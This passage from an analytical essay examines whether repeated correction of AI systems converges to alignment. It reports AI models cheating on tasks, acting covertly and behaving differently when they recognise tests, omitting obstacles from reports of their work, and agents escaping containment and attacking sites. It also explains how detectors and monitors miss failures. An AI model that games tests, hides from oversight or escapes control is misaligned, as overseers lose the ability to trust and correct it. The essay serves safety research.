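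"True values" may also mean nothing beyond what careful reflection converges to. If people's reflection does not converge, there are no fixed values for the overseer to be wrong about, and $b$ is not a definite number. The practical problem would remain, because people's opinions would shape the system while the system changed the society that forms their opinions. As one reader of the essay noted, a series of steps that each seem reasonable at the time could end in any of several stable states, including some that people today would reject.

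Dai's objection matters a great deal for the long-term future, but less for whether a system does what people intend, because a system that faithfully carries out a prejudiced request is still doing what was intended. Overseers can also be wrong about the system itself, and this does affect whether it does what they intend. If they believe a correction worked when it didn't, they will stop correcting too early.

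### Errors that people and their AI helpers both miss

Developers increasingly hope to give this checking to AI systems. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches how to align the next. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents and use them to assess the generation after that. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, although they may make mistakes or cheat on individual tasks. They argue that the plan could still convince everyone that a misaligned system is safe.

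Their reason is that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't give an advanced system a real opportunity to do serious harm to see whether it takes it. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the advanced system.

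Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use the same example of ten papers that share an assumption. Detectors with correlated misses cause a similar problem, but here the correlated errors are in the reasons for trusting the system.

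AI helpers could make these errors harder to find. As with detectors, training them on human approval can leave in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents that share parameters and training data tend to make the same mistakes. AI helpers may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. In the model above, AI helpers could make each round of correction more effective while leaving the bias unchanged or increasing it.

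Science has often recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields, but they argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on it, because an overconfident assessment could lead to a catastrophic deployment before anyone finds the mistake.

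Bowkis and colleagues show that such a failure is possible but do not estimate how likely it is. The errors they cite in current models are mostly easy to catch. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, tried to cheat in 45% of cases when given impossible coding tasks. They also describe two ways to reduce the bias, which they consider promising but unsolved. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge well and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could break a difficult judgement into easier parts that people can check. The first approach requires someone to know that the skill did carry over, and the second requires a way to combine correlated judgements.

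### Running out of visible problems

Gillen objects to the basin argument for a different reason. Engineers correct a system by repeatedly noticing a problem, understanding it and designing a fix. He expects this process to remove all the detectable problems quickly and then "run out of fuel" while the most important problems remain.

He asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test it as often as necessary, but only on a lake, and has to promise a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling, but not what storm waves do to a rusted joint. If the builder fixes only the problems found on the lake, the ship will work perfectly there but may still fail in the storm. The builder also has to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship accordingly.

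Now suppose that in the model, 0.1 of the initial error of 0.4 appears only in conditions nobody can test. Correction halves the visible 0.3 each round and, for simplicity, adds no bias. After ten rounds the tests show an error of 0.0003, but the true error is still slightly above 0.1. Someone who sees only the test results would conclude that the system is converging to perfect alignment.

For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm is a distribution shift caused by its own development. Gillen imagines an AI that has helped to run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself, dropped habits it found unhelpful and thought hard about why it does what it does. He uses human examples to suggest how behaviour that looks fine early on could change as a result. A person may have an ambition that doesn't affect their behaviour until it becomes achievable. Another may keep a habit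 that pleases their parents until they examine it and decide they don't endorse it. A third may imagine what a mentor would say, but only when the mentor knows more than they do, so the mentor's influence disappears as they learn.

A corrigible system is supposed to warn its developers about such shifts. Gillen answers that the system knows no more about most of them than the developers do, since it would also be guessing how it will change. If the developers see a worrying sign, they may retrain the system until the sign disappears, which could remove the cause or only hide it.

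He considers several ways to keep the process going. Developers could improve their tools for looking inside models and predicting the effects of training. He agrees that each problem solved this way helps, but thinks the benefit soon levels off. Developers could also take the system through the shift slowly, testing and retraining throughout. He replies that a system with above-human research ability could recognise the tests, so they would stop providing evidence when it mattered most. The system's written reasoning might reveal a change of goals as it happens, but it can't include a motive the system has not yet discovered in itself.

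Gillen concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". He bases that conclusion on an exercise in which he lists flaws that would pass every test and still cause trouble later. He admits that the exercise can produce far-fetched flaws and that he could miss real ones for lack of imagination. The exercise supports his claim that many such flaws are possible, but it is weaker support for near certainty of failure, because the probability of each flaw is a guess.

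### Replies to the cargo-ship argument

In the comments, one reader asked why the system couldn't pass through a middle stage where it is starting to meet a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes, such as a slow shift in how much the system thinks its overseer knows. He expected most changes to be abrupt, because someone who notices that they don't endorse a habit usually notices it all at once. The reader answered that changing the habit can still take years, and that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, having doubts long before they lose it. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy, with the developers as a pastor trying to catch the doubts in time.

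This exchange weakens his case considerably. If some important changes happen gradually, a corrigible system could report them early, and the basin argument needs only enough such warnings. But this doesn't cover every change, and a system that could improve itself quickly might pass through the middle stage before anyone responded.

Another reader pointed out that shipbuilders can test for rust by putting joints in warm seawater, where a month might do the damage of ten years, and then measuring how strong the joints still are. Engineers in every safety-critical field extend their tests in this way, a little at a time. Gillen replied that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe conditions takes more theoretical understanding than anyone has of AI. The rust test supports the reader's point that engineers can reproduce long-term conditions in a laboratory, but it also supports Gillen's, because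 it works only when they can measure how much faster metal rusts in warm water. Nobody knows how much reflection by an AI in a test corresponds to a year of independent research.

The same reader proposed a system that is uncertain about what people want and tries to learn it. Such a system would treat a correction from its overseer as evidence, and a good reasoner never stops responding to evidence. Even a very confident system should look for a new hypothesis if it observes something it considered a billion-to-one coincidence. Gillen objected that such a system defers to people only while they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned what it can from them, it has no reason to let them overrule it, and its designers may no longer be able to fix a mistake in how it learns. The reader was willing to accept that outcome, arguing that by then the system would understand human values at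 least as well as people could explain them.

The disagreement is about what correction is for. The need for correction can end if it only supplies information, but if it also protects against flaws in how the system learns, people need it most when the system is confident and wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues are less worried than Gillen about one kind of distribution shift. They consider continued training on deployment data a promising way to keep an agent's performance from declining after deployment. This fits the earlier result that retraining can keep the average loss low when each decision has little at stake. But that result required someone to score the decisions correctly, and the shift Gillen describes would undermine that scoring.

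### When trial and error breaks down

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that people will probably survive if they can align AI by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. It concludes that the danger is mostly in worlds where this loop breaks, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

He names a sudden jump in capabilities and deliberate deception as well-known ways for the loop to break, but considers other ways more robust. One is that developers unintentionally reward a system for hiding problems. He compares this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, after which the programs fail silently. He considers training on human feedback uniquely bad for this reason.

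Developers may also not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a working design, but never thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb. An AI adviser might not solve this. If one adviser tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode, and another tells him that it gives visions, he lacks the background to tell which is right. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but revealing its harm would have taken decades of large-scale testing.

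His last reason comes from Christiano. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not which ones help him decide whether he *should* vote for her, because successful help and successful manipulation can look the same.

One critic replied that the essay rests on a false dichotomy between worlds where the loop works and worlds where it fails. The critic argued that training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and that if success depends on crossing some threshold, a method that moves developers part of the way could decide the outcome. Wentworth answered that such middle cases are very rare. Companies already fix the problems customers notice, so he thinks either this ordinary effort will be enough or a little more of it will not help. He also put the probability that the loop fails for advanced AI close to 1.

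The critic is right about the structure of the argument. How much correction helps is a matter of degree, like $c$ and $b$ in the model, and Wentworth's conclusion depends on his separate belief that middle cases are rare. His examples show how the loop can break, but they give little evidence of how often developers narrowly miss success. The critic also noted that Christiano, whose voting example Wentworth relies on, is far less pessimistic about the same problem.

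### Unlikely to work or certain to fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, Harms (2025) says he thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. He disputes only the claim that anyone can know it would fail.

He imagines a system called Yunna, comparable to a thousand very intelligent people working together at high speed. Its developers have trained it on a huge number of examples of corrigible behaviour, some of them mistaken. Experts watch its reasoning and its internal activity, and try to trick it into misbehaving. Harms goes through Wentworth's reasons and finds that each could defeat this project but that none has to. He gives a 25% chance that a jump in capabilities causes disaster, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is. If these are independent,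 the chance of success is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%.$$

Harms describes the figures as thinking out loud. The result also depends on assuming that the three dangers are independent. With the same figures, the chance of success would be 30% if the other disasters happened only in worlds where confusion would have been fatal anyway, and zero if the three dangers overlapped as little as possible.

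Harms hopes, in part, that a nearly corrigible system would search its own mind for problems. In a comment on his essay, Wentworth objects that training can't select for this because it can reward only outputs that sound like the result of such a search, and these may be easier to fake than to produce honestly. Language models already invent accounts of how they reached an answer.

Harms answers with the analogy of a student learning algebra. A student who solves one equation may be cheating or following a memorised rule, so the teacher can check for devices, set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. No single test is conclusive, but each one the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Harms accepts that motives are harder to test than abilities, especially in a system that knows it is being watched. He adds that developers need good behaviour only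 in the situations where they are still making corrections, which are the ones they can train on most directly.

Wentworth replies that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related. They may not even know which way the result should change their minds, so the right response is often to ignore it. He thinks that fields avoid this problem when someone who uses the results can recognise a bad one, as customers can with many products, and that other fields mostly fail to make progress.

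His warning is strongest for a test that the system can recognise and that developers have trained it to pass, but it goes too far as a general rule. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, for example, the researchers knew which answers were lies, so they could see when training had produced honesty and when evasion. Harms's algebra teacher also knows the correct answers. Nobody has a set of known answers for checking an advanced system's motives. The best reply available to Harms is that some tests can still be informative if they would give different results for honest and dishonest systems.

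### The first critical attempt

Arguments about trial and error often conflate two claims. One is that the first attempt at which failure would be irreversible has to succeed. The other is that people can learn nothing useful before that attempt.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, on "the first critical try", though he does not claim it would be impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he thinks Yudkowsky often goes from there to claiming that people can learn nothing beforehand. Christiano rejects that claim because researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and from failures that do no lasting damage. Christiano himself worries that nothing forces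 developers to solve the problem before they go ahead.

In the model, with $c = 0.5$ and $b = 0.02$, the error after $n$ rounds is $0.04 + 0.36 \times 0.5^n$. If the critical attempt can tolerate an error of 0.05, six safe rounds of correction are enough. If it can tolerate only 0.03, no number of rounds is enough, although the developers learn something from every one. They would first have to reduce their own bias, for example with a better theory of how training shapes a system's goals. If tests also miss part of the error, as in the cargo-ship case, the developers could wrongly believe that they had met the requirement.

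Developers might avoid a single critical attempt by giving a system more independence in small steps, but then every step has to go well. Twenty steps that each carry a 1% risk of irreversible failure have a combined risk of about 18%, close to the risk of one large step that has a 20% chance of failing. Small steps are much safer than a large one only if developers can detect what changed at each step and use what they learn to make the next less dangerous.

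## What experiments show and which tests would decide

Researchers can partly measure what a correction has changed and what it has left in place. They can check how far the correction generalizes beyond the failures that prompted it, whether the model behaves the same outside tests, and how many failures the detectors miss.

### Repairing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to repair alignment failures in other models. They chose ten kinds of failure that already have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), obeying planted instructions and exploiting loopholes in a task. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce the failure in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier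 research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried to beat that score for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a test, the trained one scores $s_1$, and a perfect score is 1, the share of headroom closed is

$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half its headroom, the gap between its starting score and 100%. Each kind of failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 50% of the headroom on two tests and 2% on a third gives a combined score of 17%, where an ordinary average would give 34%. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following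 instructions.

Each kind of failure had one further test that the agents never saw. The agents' best method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten kinds. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that stages conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. However, when the agents optimised against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A broad set of examples therefore seems very important if a repair is to remove a whole family of faults rather than just one.

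The repairs made these failures less common but did not eliminate them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete setup achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten kinds of failure. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the best one would still look about 8 points better than it was.

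In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit shows that the two are similar only on these ten failures.

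A monitor checked all 1,601 of the agents' attempts, and a review confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. None became a reported result, but 39 is a minimum because nobody knows how many cases of cheating the monitor missed.

Agents that work by raising a score can do nothing about a failure that has no score. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are unknown or too minor in today's models, and that these could become dangerous in more capable ones. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which makes each trial slow. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive heavy training on other tasks. Their experiment is good evidence that repair can generalise within a known kind of failure, but it does not establish whether repairing known kinds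 has any effect on unknown ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Covert misbehaviour is harder to measure, because a model that hides its actions from users may also hide them from testers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises the findings. The training only partly worked. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and they misbehaved more when the researchers removed that awareness.

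Covert actions can therefore become less frequent after such training either because the model is less inclined to take them or because it recognises more tests. For example, a model might act covertly 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If training leaves both rates unchanged but raises the share of tests the model recognises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, although the model is as likely as before to act covertly when it thinks it is unobserved.

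Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

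Models respected the warning in 61% of attempts where they correctly identified the test's purpose, but in only 23% of those where they mistook it for a test of resisting planted instructions. This may be because a warning from an unfamiliar source can look like a planted instruction. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments and reports that awareness of a test changes behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, across models. Developers therefore cannot correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. The study by OpenAI and Apollo supports the claim that training reduces covert actions in tests, but is much weaker evidence about the models'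 dispositions.

### Recovery without correction

A model might also return to acceptable behaviour by itself. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, looked for this in conversations where 48 master's students in Rome tried to make Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, give harmful answers. Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, labelled every answer in 597 conversations as safe or unsafe. It labelled at least one answer unsafe in 202 of them, and in 87 of those a safe answer came later. Where the model recovered, unsafe spells lasted 1.6 turns on average and the safe spells afterwards lasted 3.7.

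A larger version of the classifier found recoveries in only 66 conversations, with unsafe spells of 2.1 turns and safe ones of 2.3. It agreed with human judgements on 70% of conversations, compared with 77% for the smaller one. Sorokoletova and colleagues call their results preliminary.

The short unsafe spells could occur even if the model never noticed its mistakes. If each answer had an independent 39% chance of being unsafe, the average unsafe spell would last $1/(1-0.39)$, or about 1.6 turns, which matches the first classifier's figure. Some recoveries also followed harmless messages, so the student may have stopped attacking. A recovery can limit the harm from one conversation, but the model's parameters do not change during it, so the same attack may work again in the next.

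### OpenAI's corrections in 2026

In one public case, OpenAI corrected its own practice after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August. It also strengthened the security of its tests.

Training had resumed by 20 September, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects this incident to a second pause, which began later that week. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the July attack had not been enough. OpenAI said that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and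 that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access for the models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had first tasked teams of agents with breaking out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

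The September escape is only weak evidence that correction does not converge, because incidents also recur while a process is slowly converging. Suppose we would expect one serious incident in the two months after a repair if correction is converging, and two if it has levelled off. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one is 63% in the first case and 86% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should be only 58% confident, after an incident, that correction has levelled off.

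The count of incidents is also unreliable. Between July and September, OpenAI's models and the work they did may both have changed, and people were looking harder for incidents. The reporting rules changed on 16 September, when OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of behaviour from the previous six months. An increase in reports after that date could reflect the new framework rather than more failures.

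Public counts may be far too low as well. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If the state's figure is right, the public incidents could not have shown a trend.

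The recurrence shows that OpenAI restarted training with safeguards that turned out to be inadequate, so its process for deciding when a repair was good enough had failed at least once. Bowkis and colleagues fear this kind of overconfidence in safety assessments. The recurrence does not show whether the failure rate was falling.

### Four tests that could separate the answers

Better evidence would come from measurements for which the two answers predict different results.

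| Measurement | If correction leads to alignment | If correction only bounds failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per decision as use grows | Keep falling, roughly as 1/*t* or faster | Fall, then level off |
| Kinds of failure left out of training | Fall along with the trained kinds | Stay about the same |
| Bad proposals with the detector off | Stay rare | Stay common, or increase |
| Corrected failures in the next model | Stay rare before any new repair | Return at about their old rate |

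The measurement of failures per decision can separate a vanishing rate from a bounded one. The other three bear on the model's disposition.

#### Does the failure rate level off?

When the failure rate falls as $1/t$, each tenfold increase in use adds about the same number of failures. For the hypothetical agent with faults at ten levels of frequency, that number is about ten. A variant of this agent has one additional fault that causes a failure every ten days and is never repaired.

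| Period | Expected failures with every fault repairable | With one extra fault that repair never reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Days 10 to 100 | 10 | 19 |
| Days 100 to 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Ten days of data would not be enough to tell these cases apart, while 1,000 days would make the difference obvious. But if the fault goes unrepaired because the detector never flags it, an operator who counts only flagged failures will see ten in every period. The operator needs a count that doesn't depend on the detector, such as users' later complaints. Reviewing random decisions would be slow because the extra fault causes one failure in ten million decisions, so reviewers would have to check about 30 million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

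New kinds of work or faulty repairs can also cause a temporary plateau, so the operator should compare periods with similar work and check whether the plateau persists.

#### Do untrained failures fall too?

In their held-out tests, Chen and colleagues used new examples of the same kinds of failure they had trained against. A stricter test would repair nine of the ten kinds, measure the tenth, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. If repairs change something general in the model, the tenth kind should also become less frequent. The result is hard to predict because, as Chen and colleagues warn, mitigating one failure can worsen another. When they repaired all ten together in the early version of Opus, they rejected methods that made other failures worse.

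The experimenters would also have to check that the model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request commits few failures of most kinds but doesn't help people with ordinary requests. Correction may well generalize only partly. If failures of the kinds the model was trained on fell by 80% and other kinds fell by 40%, correction would have worked well beyond its examples, but developers would still need to know what happens after further rounds.

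#### Does good behaviour depend on the detector?

An operator can run an agent in a sandbox with its detector off and count the bad actions it proposes. Counting the failures that get through would be misleading, because that number rises when the detector is off even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The test needs many decisions. If one proposal in 10,000 is bad whether the detector is on or off, a million decisions in each condition should produce about 100 bad proposals, with chance variation of about 10. An increase to 200 would be clear. With only 10,000 decisions in each condition, the same doubling would raise the expected count from one to two, a difference that could easily be chance.

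If nothing reveals whether the detector is on, an agent that behaves well only under observation will act the same in both halves. The operator then learns the overall proposal rate but not what the agent would do if it believed it was safe from detection. If the operator instead tells the agent that the detector is off, the agent may suspect a test. Researchers can partly avoid this by changing a model's internal activity so that it treats a situation more or less like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews research in which such changes shifted safety-relevant behaviour. A model whose behaviour barely changed would give some evidence of an aligned disposition, provided that the intervention really changed how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

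#### Do corrected failures come back?

Developers can keep a library of corrected failures and test the next model on them before repairing it. They need variants kept out of training, because a model may pass the original cases only by having learned them.

OpenAI's recent models offer a partial example. In late September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over how well it stayed within its authorised scope and how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to those of the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also easier at first to trick into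 answering high-risk requests, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses them.

At least one problem with honest reporting therefore grew worse between released models, even after OpenAI had publicly named reporting as a weakness. The similar scores elsewhere are harder to interpret. thezvi takes them as a sign of lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. Holding the failure rate steady in a more capable model could equally count as progress. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, so identical scores from two generations need not mean identical behaviour.

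### Estimating what two detectors both missed

All these measurements depend on knowing roughly how many failures escaped notice. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later checking what share of a new catch is marked. This method, called *capture–recapture*, can also be used to estimate the number of missed failures, with two detectors serving as the two catches.

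Let one detector flag 80 failures and another flag 60 from the same decisions, with 48 failures on both lists. The first list contains 48 of the second detector's 60 failures, or 80%. If the detectors' catches are independent, the first list should also contain 80% of all failures. Its 80 entries are then 80% of the total, which gives

$$\hat N = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100.$$

The two lists together contain $80 + 60 - 48 = 92$ different failures, so if the total is about 100, as estimated, both detectors missed about eight. The estimated total has a standard error of about four from chance alone.

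Detectors with correlated misses make this estimate too low. Failures that are easy for both detectors fill up the overlap, which makes each detector look more thorough than it is. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, let $c$ be the probability that a detector catches a given failure, which varies from failure to failure. Two detectors of the same kind each flag about $N\,E[c]$ failures and share about $N\,E[c^2]$. The estimate is then

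$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{E[c]^2}{E[c^2]} = \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(c)/E[c]^2}.$$

This estimate equals the true number only if every failure is equally easy to catch. Suppose there are 200 failures, and each detector catches each of the 100 easy ones with probability 0.9 and each of the 100 hard ones with probability 0.1. Each detector's list would have about 100 entries, and about 82 failures would appear on both. The estimate would be about 122 failures, of which about 118 would be on at least one list. The operator would conclude that the detectors had missed about four failures, when they had missed about 82.

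Failures that neither detector can catch do not affect the calculation. In the example with 80, 60 and 48, another 50 such failures would leave every count unchanged and the estimate at 100. The estimate can also be too high if each detector is good at catching what the other misses, because the overlap is then small. That is less likely for detectors trained on similar data, so an operator should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

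OpenAI's incidents would suit the method if the company and outside investigators published separate lists whose entries could be matched. But outsiders mostly find incidents that leave public traces, and those are probably easier for OpenAI to find too.

### What a clean test can establish

When testers find no failures, they have no overlap to work with, but the number of trials still limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives $pn \approx 3$, so the 95% upper bound is

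$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three thousand clean trials therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The hypothetical agent, which makes a bad proposal once in 10,000 decisions, would pass such a test 74% of the time even without correction.

Greater confidence requires more trials. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 clean trials. They add that this figure assumes the testers recognise every failure and the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use. If a detector recognises only a share $d$ of failures, the 95% bound after $n$ clean trials becomes $3/(dn)$. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured, 3,000 clean trials would support a bound of 1 in 830. The test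 puts no limit on the rate of any kind of failure that the detector never recognises.

A small doubt about the assumptions can outweigh a great deal of testing. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is confident, except for a doubt $x$, that the failure rate is below $y$. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the rate is $y$ if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure on the next use is then

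$$(1-x)y + x = x + y - xy.$$

An expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 can guarantee only about 1 in 100, because the guarantee assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. This is deliberately pessimistic, since a system that always fails would be noticed at once, and trials without failures improve the guarantee. But it explains why a developer who is 1% unsure whether the model recognised the test cannot ignore that 1%.

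Bishop and colleagues describe how this problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

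Much stricter requirements are beyond the reach of testing. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993 about software whose failure could kill people. If somebody has no prior reason to favour any particular failure rate, and a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, its chance of running for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing thus has even odds of running another thousand without failing. Some flight-control systems must average less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

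AI systems can accumulate evidence faster than aircraft. The hypothetical agent makes a billion decisions in less than three years, and a thousand copies would need about a day. But irreversible failures may require an even lower failure rate. To keep the total risk of such a failure below 1% over ten years, the agent could fail in no more than about one in 370 billion decisions. A single agent would need about 3,000 years of failure-free trials to support that rate, and retraining would weaken the evidence by changing the system. Confidence at that level has to come partly from something other than testing, such as a strict limit on what the agent can do.

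### Planting failures

Testers can measure a miss rate more directly by planting failures and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 190 of 200, its miss rate on them is 5%. If the same detector also flagged 95 real failures, the testers would estimate 100 real failures in all. If it flagged all 200 planted failures, its miss rate would be below 1.5% with 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ rule.

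These figures apply to real failures only if the planted ones are equally hard to catch. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of planted commands and 17% of real cases. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the difference could be due to chance. But planted failures may well be easier to catch, because somebody had to think of them. Testers can make planted failures more realistic by reusing ones that users reported after the detector had missed them, though this sample still leaves out failures that users never recognised.

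Researchers can also plant a fault in the model itself by training in a hidden behaviour. They then ask a separate team to repair the model, without saying what the behaviour is, and check whether it is gone. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can measure $q$, the share of repairs that fix the cause of a failure instead of hiding it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier work of this kind, in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. A planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by accident, so researchers would need to try many kinds of fault before relying on the result.
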